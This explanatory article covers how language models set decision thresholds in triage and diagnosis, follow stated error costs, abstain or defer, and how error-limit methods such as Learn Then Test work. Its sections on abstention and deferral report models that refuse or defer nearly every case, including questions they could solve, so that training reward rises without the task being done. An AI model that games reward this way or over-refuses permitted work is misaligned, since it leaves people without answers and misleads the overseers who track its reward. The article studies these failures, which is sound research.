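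The study could not estimate a cost ratio for ChatGPT Health because nobody had asked the product for probabilities. It instead compared the product's published error rates with those that GPT-5-mini's probabilities would give at each possible threshold. At the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini would. No single cost ratio can explain this gap, because changing the ratio only trades one kind of error for the other.

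Using different thresholds for similar patients could produce such a gap. Suppose a low threshold catches 95% of emergencies with 20% false alarms, and a high one catches 40% with no false alarms. A system that chose between them at random, using each half the time, would catch about 68% with 10% false alarms. A single threshold in between might catch 85% at the same false-alarm rate. Yamin and colleagues also suggest that ChatGPT Health may not have followed one consistent utility function. The gap was much smaller in the larger analysis.

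That analysis gives a detection rate of 42% with 8% false alarms. The paper attributes these figures to GPT-5-mini, but they nearly match ChatGPT Health's published answers, which imply a detection rate of about 41%. Either way, the detection rate sounds worse than it is, because about nine in ten of ChatGPT Health's misses involved patients for whom the physicians also considered it acceptable to see a doctor within 24–48 hours.

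The recovered default cost ratios varied widely between models and between reasoning levels of the same model, from moderate to strong weighting of missed emergencies. None of the 18 configurations treated needless referrals as the worse error by default, although ChatGPT Health appeared to. The difference could come from OpenAI's instructions to the product, the four-level answer format or inaccurate probabilities. A hospital therefore can't determine a product's cost ratio just from knowing which model it uses.

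### Telling a model what the errors cost

The researchers then tested seven cost ratios stated in the prompt, from 1:100 (a needless referral is 100 times as bad as a missed emergency) to 100:1 (the reverse). For a ratio of 10:1, the prompt gave a missed emergency a cost of 10 and a needless referral a cost of 1, and asked for the decision with the lowest expected cost. They estimated the implied ratio again from the answers to all 1,248 cases.

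| Models | Change in the implied ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with any amount of reasoning | Close to the stated ratio over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, with reasoning | Close to the stated ratio over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, without reasoning | Little change |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with any amount of reasoning | Right direction, but smaller than requested |

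Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models kept a high implied ratio even when prompted to treat needless visits as far worse than missed emergencies. The Claude models fell short of the requested ratio mainly at extremes such as 100:1. Stating a probability threshold instead of two costs gave similar results.

A muted response to the stated cost ratio can help at 1:100, because few hospitals would want a model to refer only patients with at least a 99% risk, as that ratio requires. But if a hospital asks for 100:1 and the model acts on a much lower ratio, it will miss emergencies that the hospital wanted it to catch.

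Extreme ratios are also hard to measure. A ratio of 100:1 puts the threshold at about 1%, and 50:1 puts it at about 2%. The choice model can distinguish them only if the language model gives many patients probabilities in that narrow range. The weaker models' probabilities covered only a limited range, so some of their apparent failure to follow instructions could be due to this measurement problem.

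Yamin and colleagues recommend testing a model at several stated ratios instead of only at its default. This would show whether a model that misses emergencies cannot recognize them or would catch them if asked to be more cautious. If nobody has stated a ratio, they want the system to ask for one or use a published default that favours safety.

### Four vignettes and the format of the answer

The AUROCs in the main analysis rest on less evidence than 576 cases would suggest. The cases were 16 versions each of 36 vignettes, only four of which were emergencies, so there were 128 pairs of an emergency and a non-emergency vignette. If all versions of a vignette received the same probability, an AUROC of 0.97 would mean that about four of these pairs were in the wrong order. The AUROCs show that the models could usually rank asthma attacks and DKA above a few dozen milder problems, but they provide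 little evidence about heart attacks or injured children.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the four emergency vignettes to six models and varied the wording and the answer format. They used only one of the 16 versions of each vignette. On those versions, ChatGPT Health had missed one of the four emergencies.

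| Description of the patient | Form of the answer | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four levels, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Wording closer to a patient's | Free text | 50% |
| Wording closer to a patient's | One letter | 21% |

For the free-text answers, two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, assigned the advice to one of the four levels, so each also judged its own answers. They assigned every answer they counted as a miss to the level "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". Many of these answers were more careful than that label suggests. For DKA without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. Neither a yes-or-no decision nor a utility table with only two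 rows can represent such a plan.

A clinician who reviewed some of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient needed the emergency department. If that view is right, most of ChatGPT Health's misses were not errors, and it missed 5 of the remaining 32 emergencies (16%). But this was one clinician's view, and the three physicians in the original study had agreed closely. The disagreement affects the detection rates and AUROCs but not the implied cost ratios, which do not depend on which answers are correct.

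Other evidence suggests that models can recognize an emergency and still choose the wrong answer. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of three small open models as they processed the vignettes. A simple classifier could tell from this activity which patients needed emergency care, with an AUROC of 0.95–1.00, both when the model was about to write free text and when it was about to pick a letter. The signal was weaker at the point where a model picked its letter. This fits the view that the models had adequate knowledge, and the fault may lie in how they turn it into a letter rather than in giving too little weight to missed emergencies.

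Ability still matters for newer models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of answers and too urgent in 5.3%, compared with 13.3% and 7.3% for Grok 4.1. If the two models differed only in their cost ratios, Grok should have made more errors of one kind and fewer of the other, but it made more of both. The difference in overly urgent advice was small enough to be due to chance.

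Nobody can repeat the test on the original January version, because it is no longer available and OpenAI has not published its instructions or exact configuration. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the release to US users in July of a version that can connect to medical records. The 48% detection rate may not apply to that version.

### Fitting a threshold to local cases

Most of the models in the triage study gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so the threshold formula would give the wrong cut-offs. Yamin and colleagues propose that a hospital collect a modest number of its own cases, have clinicians decide which were emergencies, and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost at the hospital's preferred ratio of error costs.

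Suppose a hospital considers a missed emergency five times as bad as a needless referral, and its clinicians review 250 cases:

| Model's stated probability | Cases | Emergencies | Cost of referring all | Cost of referring none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 2 | 98 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 6 | 54 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 50 | 15 | 35 | 75 |
| 0.30 | 40 | 24 | 16 | 120 |

The formula gives a threshold of 1/6, or about 0.17, so the hospital would refer only the patients in the last row, at a total cost of 131. But the model understates risk, since 30% of the patients at a stated probability of 0.10 had an emergency. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 reduces the total cost to 91.

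A threshold of 0.10 corresponds to a cost ratio of 9:1, so the hospital could get decisions that suit its real preference of 5:1 by telling the model that a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a needless referral. It could also ask the model only for a probability and apply the threshold with ordinary software. The second approach seems safer because several models only partly followed the ratios in their prompts.

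This remedy works only while patients with higher stated probabilities are at higher risk and the relationship between stated probability and risk stays stable. A model update or a different mix of patients could change that relationship, and the hospital would then need to review new cases and refit the threshold. Many sepsis alarms did more harm than good at a new hospital, possibly because this relationship had changed.

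A modest sample may also contain too few emergencies. If 2% of the people who contact a clinic have one, 500 reviewed cases would include about ten, and a few unusual patients could shift the threshold considerably. The clinic may never learn what happened to some of the people it advised to stay at home. Clinicians also need to agree on what counts as an emergency, and they disagreed about the asthma vignette.

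One threshold can't correct errors that differ between conditions. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.10 both to asthma patients, half of whom need emergency care, and to back pain patients, 2% of whom do. At a cost ratio of 5, the hospital should refer the first group and not the second, but any single threshold gives both groups the same decision. Separate thresholds for each condition would solve this but would require many more reviewed cases.

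### Diagnosis with the option to defer

In a companion study, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (May 2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues applied the same method to four diagnosis tasks. The language models judged whether a patient had structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, a fever, or colic. They could also defer, which added a third cost to the choice model.

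The lower the cost of deferral, the wider the range of probabilities over which a model should defer. If a false positive costs 1, a false negative costs 4 and deferral costs 0.02, the model should defer at any probability between 0.5% and 98%. Some models deferred in almost every case on some tasks, so their implied cost of deferral was close to zero.

The wording of the prompt may have encouraged the model to defer almost every time. The model was asked whether it could make a decision but was not told that deferral might delay treatment or require another test. Such frequent deferral also makes the ratio between the other two costs hard to estimate, because it leaves few diagnoses to infer the ratio from.

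The researchers also asked the models for the costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral. They then calculated how many of the models' decisions agreed with the self-reported costs and how many agreed with the costs recovered from behaviour.

| Model | Self-reported, for the task in general | Self-reported, for each patient | Recovered from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
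| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

The models usually reported a higher ratio of false-negative to false-positive costs than their behaviour implied. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models describe their own objectives poorly, but they asked what the relative costs *should* be, not which costs the models used. A doctor could also sincerely answer that a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and then act on a ratio of 5.

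The comparison favours the recovered costs because the researchers chose them to fit those same decisions. On the diabetes task, the recovered costs matched 99% of decisions by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and its self-reported costs matched none. Such a high match rate can also be nearly meaningless, because if a model nearly always defers, a very low cost of deferral will predict nearly all its decisions.

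Stating costs in the prompt usually moved the implied costs toward the target, but sometimes moved them away from it. They moved away in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, in 25% with minimal reasoning, and most often for DeepSeek-R1. These results are worse than those of the later triage study, which tested mostly newer models on a simpler choice.

Including a probability in the prompt also changed the implied costs. The models became more decisive, as if the cost of deferral had risen, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate for the same patient. Under expected utility theory, repeating that estimate should change nothing, because it adds no information about the patient or the stakes. The models' decisions also became more consistent, with the new recovered costs matching 85–100% of them.

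### Is an implied cost ratio a preference?

Savage derived utilities from choices, and by that standard there is some reason to call the implied cost ratios preferences. For each model, a single ratio reproduced most of the triage decisions, and in capable models that ratio changed when the prompt stated new costs. The ratios barely changed when researchers added small random errors to the stated probabilities.

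A preference should also help predict what a model will do in a new situation. The diagnosis study tested this by predicting how much each prompt would reduce the total cost of the model's errors and deferrals. For prompts that stated costs, the researchers replaced the implied costs with the stated ones and kept the model's probabilities the same. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used costs recovered from the model's answers to the new prompt, but those answers are the behaviour the calculation is supposed to predict.

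To predict improvements from prompts that supplied the correct probability, the researchers kept the implied costs and replaced only the probabilities. If the costs were a stable preference, these predictions should have been at least as accurate. But the correlation between predicted and actual improvements was −0.26, so cases with larger predicted improvements tended to improve slightly less. The correlation reached 0.75 only after the researchers re-estimated the costs from the new answers.

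In the choice model, a habit can also look like a preference. Suppose the model with the line −4 + 20p had a slight tendency to answer "no", which lowered its log odds of referral by 1 for every patient. The line would become −5 + 20p, and the implied cost ratio would fall from 4 to 3. A different question format could remove that tendency and restore the old ratio, although the stakes for the patients had not changed.

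Stating costs in a prompt can also change a model's probabilities. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found that small models often act against their own stated probabilities and change them when a prompt mentions payoffs, though fine-tuning can reduce both problems. These shifts in probability make it harder to tell whether a prompt has changed a model's costs or its estimate of the risk.

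People's answers about health also depend on how researchers ask, but we would still say that people have preferences, so inconsistent answers alone don't show that a model has none. But the evidence so far gives little reason to expect a model's implied cost ratio to carry over from one task to another. It is safer to read the ratio as a summary of how one model behaves with a particular prompt and answer format.

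Such a summary still helps a hospital understand how the system it has bought will treat its patients. It can show whether the model fails to refer patients despite giving them a high probability of serious illness, or gives low probabilities to patients who turn out to be seriously ill. The hospital should measure the ratio in the exact configuration it plans to use, and again after any change to the model, the prompt or the answer format.

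## Language models trained to act on stated costs or to abstain

Stating the error costs in a prompt changed the triage models' decisions unevenly. In October 2026, Yamin and colleagues reported trying to train small models to follow stated costs. Small models are useful to organizations that have to keep their data on their own computers, or that need cheaper and faster answers than a large model can give.

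### One decision described in eight ways

The researchers took 20 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions, machine failures and student dropouts. They turned ten records from each into short written descriptions, for 200 cases in total. Each case came with five pairs of error costs, ranging from a false positive ten times as bad as a false negative to the reverse, so the decision thresholds ran from 91% to 9%.

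They also described every decision in eight ways. Here are four of them, for a false negative that is five times as bad as a false positive:

| Description | Options | Stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Intervene or hold | Intervening costs 100. Without it, the event causes a loss of 600. |
| Bet | Bet or decline | A winning bet gains 500 and a losing one costs 100. |
| Fee | Contingency or flat fee | The flat fee pays 100 for certain. The contingency fee pays 600 if the event happens. |
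| Ratio | Act or hold | A missed event is five times as bad as acting needlessly. |

The threshold is 1/6 in every row. At a probability of 0.3, the expected cost is 100 for intervening and 180 for holding. The bet gains an average of 0.3 × 500 − 0.7 × 100 = 80, and the contingency fee pays an average of 180 instead of 100. The advantage of acting is 80 in all three cases, so the wording should make no difference.

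Yamin and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the largest with 12 billion parameters. They first asked each model five times for the probability of the event, without mentioning a decision, and averaged the answers. Then, in a new conversation, they gave the model the same facts and the costs, and asked for both a probability and a decision. This distinguishes the fault of changing the probability because of the stakes from the fault of choosing an action that contradicts the probability in the same answer.

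When the models answered without writing out any reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their own stated probabilities, compared with half for a coin toss. Larger models did little better. Stating the stakes also moved the probabilities by about 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation between answers.

### Training a model on its own probabilities

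The researchers then fine-tuned each model on example answers containing the probability it had given before seeing the costs and the action that follows from that probability. Some models learned to give only the answer, and others to write out the calculation first. To test what carried over to new situations, the researchers kept five datasets out of training and left two of the eight descriptions out of each training run.

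When the models answered directly, fine-tuning reduced contradictions for every model. The improvement carried over to new subjects, where error rates were within three percentage points of those on familiar subjects for five of the six models. But when training left out a whole type of payoff description, such as both the bet and a similar trading contract, the models still contradicted themselves in 16–43% of decisions. They had apparently learned to read particular kinds of offer better than to make the general comparison.

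Written calculations worked best. After training, three of the larger models erred in fewer than 2% of decisions on familiar descriptions. But these three had erred in only 5–8% before training when prompted to reason step by step, so most of the improvement was available without training. On entirely new types of description, two of them did worse after training than before.

The probabilities showed the opposite pattern. Fine-tuning on direct answers cut the shift caused by the stakes to between 2 and 12 percentage points. A new description added at most 2 points to this shift, while a new subject doubled or tripled it.

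### Noticing that a cost is missing

If a prompt omits the cost of one error, the model has no threshold to apply. A coherent model should give its probability, name the missing cost and decline to decide. Yamin and colleagues tested this by replacing the sentence that stated a cost with an irrelevant one of similar length. For example, a prompt about a student at risk of dropping out gave the length of an intervention (45 minutes) instead of the cost of an unnecessary intervention. Half the prompts contained both costs, and the rest lacked one or both.

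Before training, models that answered directly identified the situation correctly in 11–43% of cases. A model that always answered that both costs were present would have scored 50%, so the models probably also reported costs as missing when both were present. After fine-tuning on direct answers, five of the six models reached at least 93%, and the smallest Gemma reached 85%.

These models still misapplied the costs in 12–27% of the complete cases. The researchers therefore combined two models. The first checks whether both costs are present and stops if they aren't. Otherwise it passes the case to the second, which was trained only on complete cases and writes out the calculation. This system was right in 88–99% of cases for five of the six models. For the smallest Gemma model, it did slightly worse than a single fine-tuned model.

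The prompts in this test stated every cost with the same phrase, that one option "leaves you" some amount "worse off" than the other. A model could score well by detecting that phrase, so the result may not hold for a doctor's notes or an insurance contract.

### A coherent model can still be wrong

These scores compare a model's decision with its own probability, not with the outcome. Suppose a model gives a 2% risk of dropping out to a group of students of whom 30% will drop out. A missed dropout costs 10 and unnecessary support costs 1, so the threshold for offering support is a 9% risk. A coherent model supports none of these students, at an average cost of 3 per student. An incoherent model that ignored its own estimate and supported all of them would have an average cost of 0.7.

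Yamin and colleagues left the model's probabilities unchanged because they wanted to teach the step from a probability to an action. The main benefit is that a hospital can then correct a coherent model's decisions by fitting the threshold to its own cases. If a model doesn't act on its probabilities, improving them may not improve its decisions.

### Penalties for wrong answers

For many questions, a language model can either answer or admit that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests reward guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way.

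They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, then

Expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, and one with an 80% chance has 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. (The paper gives the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from 67%.)

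Suppose a model has a 98% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 60% chance on each of another 50.

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Ordinary score | Score with a target of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 79 | 21 | 79 | −110 |
| Answer only the easier 50 | 49 | 1 | 49 | 40 |
| Answer nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary test ranks the guesser first, and the penalty puts it last.

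The target treats all wrong answers alike, so telling a patient with an emergency to stay at home carries the same penalty as sending a healthy one to hospital. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation. They consider it impractical to base penalties on real harm, which depends on the application and its users, and would allow somewhat arbitrary targets if these are stated in the question. That is reasonable for a general benchmark, but a hospital would still need separate penalties for the two errors.

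### Training on the penalty

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this score as a reward to train a small model on mathematics problems, with a random target in each prompt. The model's refusals hardly depended on the target. It refused too often even at a target of 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

They had more success when the model gave a confidence c with every answer and a separate rule compared c with the target. If all targets are equally likely, averaging a rescaled version of the reward over them gives 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. The expected reward for a model that is right with probability q is then 2qc − c². This is highest when c equals q, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right.

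He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a likely reason for the earlier failure. The usual training method samples several responses to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half of the responses are right and half are wrong. A right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer earns −1 at a confidence target of 0.5 or −9 at a target of 0.9. After the adjustment, the rewards are +1 and −1 at both targets, so the size of the penalty has no effect on training. It has an effect only if the sample contains right answers, wrong answers and refusals, which was rare.

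He and colleagues removed the division. Large penalties could then dominate training, so they scaled all rewards by a factor that gradually moved to 1 − t, which leaves the best decision unchanged. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's refusal rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This result counts against the view of Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), who trained a separate model for each penalty in *Honesty over Accuracy* because they doubted that one model could handle every penalty.

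An accuracy of 81% is still below a target of 90%. The shortfall was largest on obscure facts. On one set of short factual questions, where the model knew only about 5% of the answers, its accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the target, compared with 39 for a model without this training. The largest possible shortfall was 45. The trained model refused more of these questions but remained far too confident about the ones it answered.

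Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had less success with a 14-billion-parameter model. Before training, with a target of 65% or 85% stated in the prompt, the model answered 79% of trivia questions and got 43% of those wrong. None of three changes to the training method consistently improved the results across repeated runs. The reward was 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, where t is the target. The gap between the two rewards was always 1, so the target has no effect on the training signal when every sampled response attempts an answer. He and colleagues found that their own model couldn't distinguish targets if they used this version of the reward throughout, which may explain Terven and colleagues' disappointing results.

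Terven and colleagues got better results with a separate selector, a second copy of the model trained to judge whether an answer was right. An answer was shown only if the selector's estimated probability that it was right exceeded the target. Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, the selector raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate from 23% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, however, it scored slightly below zero, the score for never answering. At the 85% target, only about 66% of its answers were right. The automatic grading had rejected some valid answers, but correcting a sample of them did not bring the score above zero. The selector's probabilities had been fitted to the first set of questions, much as the sepsis systems' thresholds suited the hospitals they came from.

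### When a model stops answering

Training on penalties can also make a model refuse almost everything. In the 100-question example, the model initially averages −1.1 per question if it answers them all. It can raise this to 0 by answering none, which may be easier to learn than distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyse why the model then keeps abstaining in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. As answers become rarer, the training signal that would encourage the model to answer again fades. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but its effect fades at the same rate.

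The average reward rises throughout this process, so a developer who watches only the reward will see steady progress, even though the model in the example has given up 50 questions that it would almost always get right. The same happens in other cases where a system earns its reward without doing the task. Che and colleagues found that within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had stopped answering questions it could still solve. They recommend training the model to always give an answer and a confidence, using a proper scoring rule for the confidence, and applying the threshold only when people use the system. Autor and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers also supported applying the costs after training.

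A model that refuses more often isn't necessarily more cautious. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) describes small models trained on examples of refusal, which chose to abstain whenever a multiple-choice question offered that option, even when they could have answered. Without the option, most of them were as accurate on easy science questions as before the training. A useful test therefore has to check whether a model would have got the questions it refuses wrong.

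### Handing the case to a person

"I don't know" earns zero points whatever happens next, but in a hospital someone else then has to decide. That takes time, and the other person may be wrong. Let d be the cost of a review. If the reviewer is always right, deferral costs d, silence costs p × c_FN and an alarm costs (1 − p) × c_FP. Deferral is therefore best when

d / c_FN < p < 1 − d / c_FP

The confidence target is a special case of this rule. At a target of 0.9, compared with a right answer, "I don't know" scores 1 point less and a wrong answer scores 10 points less. Answering "I don't know" is therefore equivalent to requesting a perfect review that carries a tenth of the penalty for an error, with both kinds of error equally bad.

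Suppose the reviewer misses a share m of real events and raises a false alarm in a share f of the other cases.

Expected cost of deferral = d + p × m × c_FN + (1 − p) × f × c_FP

Deferral beats silence when

p > (d + f × c_FP) / [(1 − m) × c_FN + f × c_FP]

and it beats an alarm when

p < [(1 − f) × c_FP − d] / [(1 − f) × c_FP + m × c_FN]

For the patient who may be bleeding, a miss costs 10, a false alarm costs 1 and a nurse's check costs 0.3.

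| Nurse's errors | Defer when the risk is |
|---|---|
| None | 3% to 70% |
| Misses 5% of bleeds, false alarm in 10% of other cases | 4.2% to 43% |
| Misses 20% of bleeds, false alarm in 10% of other cases | 4.9% to 21% |

The range shrinks mainly from the top because, when a bleed is fairly likely, paging the surgeon at once is safer than asking someone who might miss it.

A review is worth most at the decision threshold, where an alarm and silence have the same expected cost. The highest price worth paying for one is

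d_max = c_FP × c_FN / (c_FP + c_FN) × (1 − m − f)

This is 0.91 for a perfect nurse and 0.77 for the nurse in the second row. If m and f add up to 1 or more, a review isn't worthwhile even if it is free. A hospital should measure both rates on the cases its system actually defers, because cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for the nurse.

### Limiting an error rate instead

Designers who would rather not say how many blocked messages are as bad as one harmful message can set a limit instead. For example, they can require that at most 5% of the messages a filter lets through are harmful. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested such limits on fast language-model classifiers that return a score instead of text. The classifiers decided whether to allow a request or keep a document, with no person available to help.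 In doubtful cases, the system blocked the request or kept the document.

The study used a method called Learn Then Test. The designer sets the limit and an acceptable chance of failure (10% in the study), lists thresholds from strict to lenient, and then collects labelled cases not used to build the system. For each threshold in turn, the method counts the messages it would let through and how many of those are harmful. A threshold passes if, were the true rate of harmful messages among those let through equal to the limit, a harmful count that low would occur at most 10% of the time. The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails and uses the most lenient one that passed. If none passes, the system blocks every message.

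For a limit of 5%, 45 passing messages are enough if none are harmful, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.10. If one message is harmful, the designer needs at least 77 in total. For a limit of 1%, the designer needs at least 230 messages even if none are harmful.

The study covered 47 combinations of model and dataset, with six limits from 5% to 50%.

| How the threshold was chosen | Share of measurable results over the limit |
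|---|---|
| Treating the model's score as a true probability | 42.0% |
| Picking the most useful threshold within the limit on labelled cases | 51.7% |
| Learn Then Test | 7.8% |

In one of the worst failures from trusting the scores, the limit was 15%, but 61% of the messages that the model let through were harmful, only slightly below the 67% in the whole dataset. Learn Then Test avoided such results partly by not certifying any threshold in 129 of the 282 settings. At a limit of 5%, it certified a threshold in only 10 of 47 settings. Its guarantee also assumes that future messages resemble the labelled ones, and attackers can easily write messages that don't.

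A limit on an average can permit decisions that the designer would reject if they were considered individually. Suppose 9,000 messages each have a 1% risk of being harmful and 1,000 have a 30% risk. Allowing all of them lets through 390 harmful messages, or 3.9%, which is within a 5% limit. But allowing the riskier group lets through 300 harmful messages to avoid blocking 700 harmless ones, which makes sense only if a harmful message is less than 2.3 times as bad as a needless block. A designer who chose 5% may have considered a harmful message 19 times as bad, since at that ratio a message should be blocked when its risk exceeds 5%.

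### Guarantees for the rare class

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) combines a limit on errors with deferral to a person. *Conformal prediction* gives each case a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, here 90%. The system acts on the label if the set has only one, and a person decides if the set contains both "event" and "no event" or neither.

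The ordinary version guarantees that its sets include the right label in 90% of cases overall, which a system can achieve by covering common cases and missing rare ones. Across 15 datasets, the sets included the right label for an average of only 30.5% of rare events and, with some models, for fewer than 1% of truck component failures. Calculating a separate cut-off for each class raised the average to 92.2%.

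The class-by-class method deferred 38% of cases for review, and a more cautious version deferred 72%. With a miss costing 10 and a false alarm 1, Singh and colleagues report an average cost per case of 0.021 for the cautious version and 0.340 for a cost-based threshold. The first figure must leave out most or all of the cost of reviews. At 0.5 per review, deferring 72% of cases would add an average of 0.36 per case, which alone exceeds the threshold's 0.340. Elsewhere they give 0.313 and 0.510 for that review cost, without explaining the difference.

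They also report that a review can be worth up to 4.35 when a miss costs 50. A review can't be worth that much if raising an alarm is an option, because an alarm never costs more than 1. Their calculation compares deferral with a fixed threshold, which probably performed badly, rather than with the best action for the deferred cases.

### What each method asks and guarantees

| Method | What the designer supplies | What the method guarantees |
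|---|---|---|
| Stated costs | The cost of each error and of a review, and accurate probabilities | The lowest expected cost, with no limit on any error rate |
| Learn Then Test | An error limit, an acceptable chance of failure and labelled cases | A 90% chance or better of not deploying a threshold that breaks the limit, with no limit on needless blocks |
| Class-by-class conformal prediction | An error limit, labelled cases from each class and people to review | The right label in at least 90% of sets for each class on average, with no limit on reviews |

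The two statistical guarantees hold even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, which is a major advantage with language models. Someone still has to make a value judgement about whether the limit should be 5% or 2%. A limit is most useful when a law or contract already sets one.

Designers can also combine a limit with costs. The Learn Then Test guarantee covers every threshold that passes, so a designer can choose the one with the lowest expected cost and keep the guarantee. In the example with 10,000 messages, a designer with a cost ratio of 19 would then block the riskier group, even though letting it through would stay within the limit.
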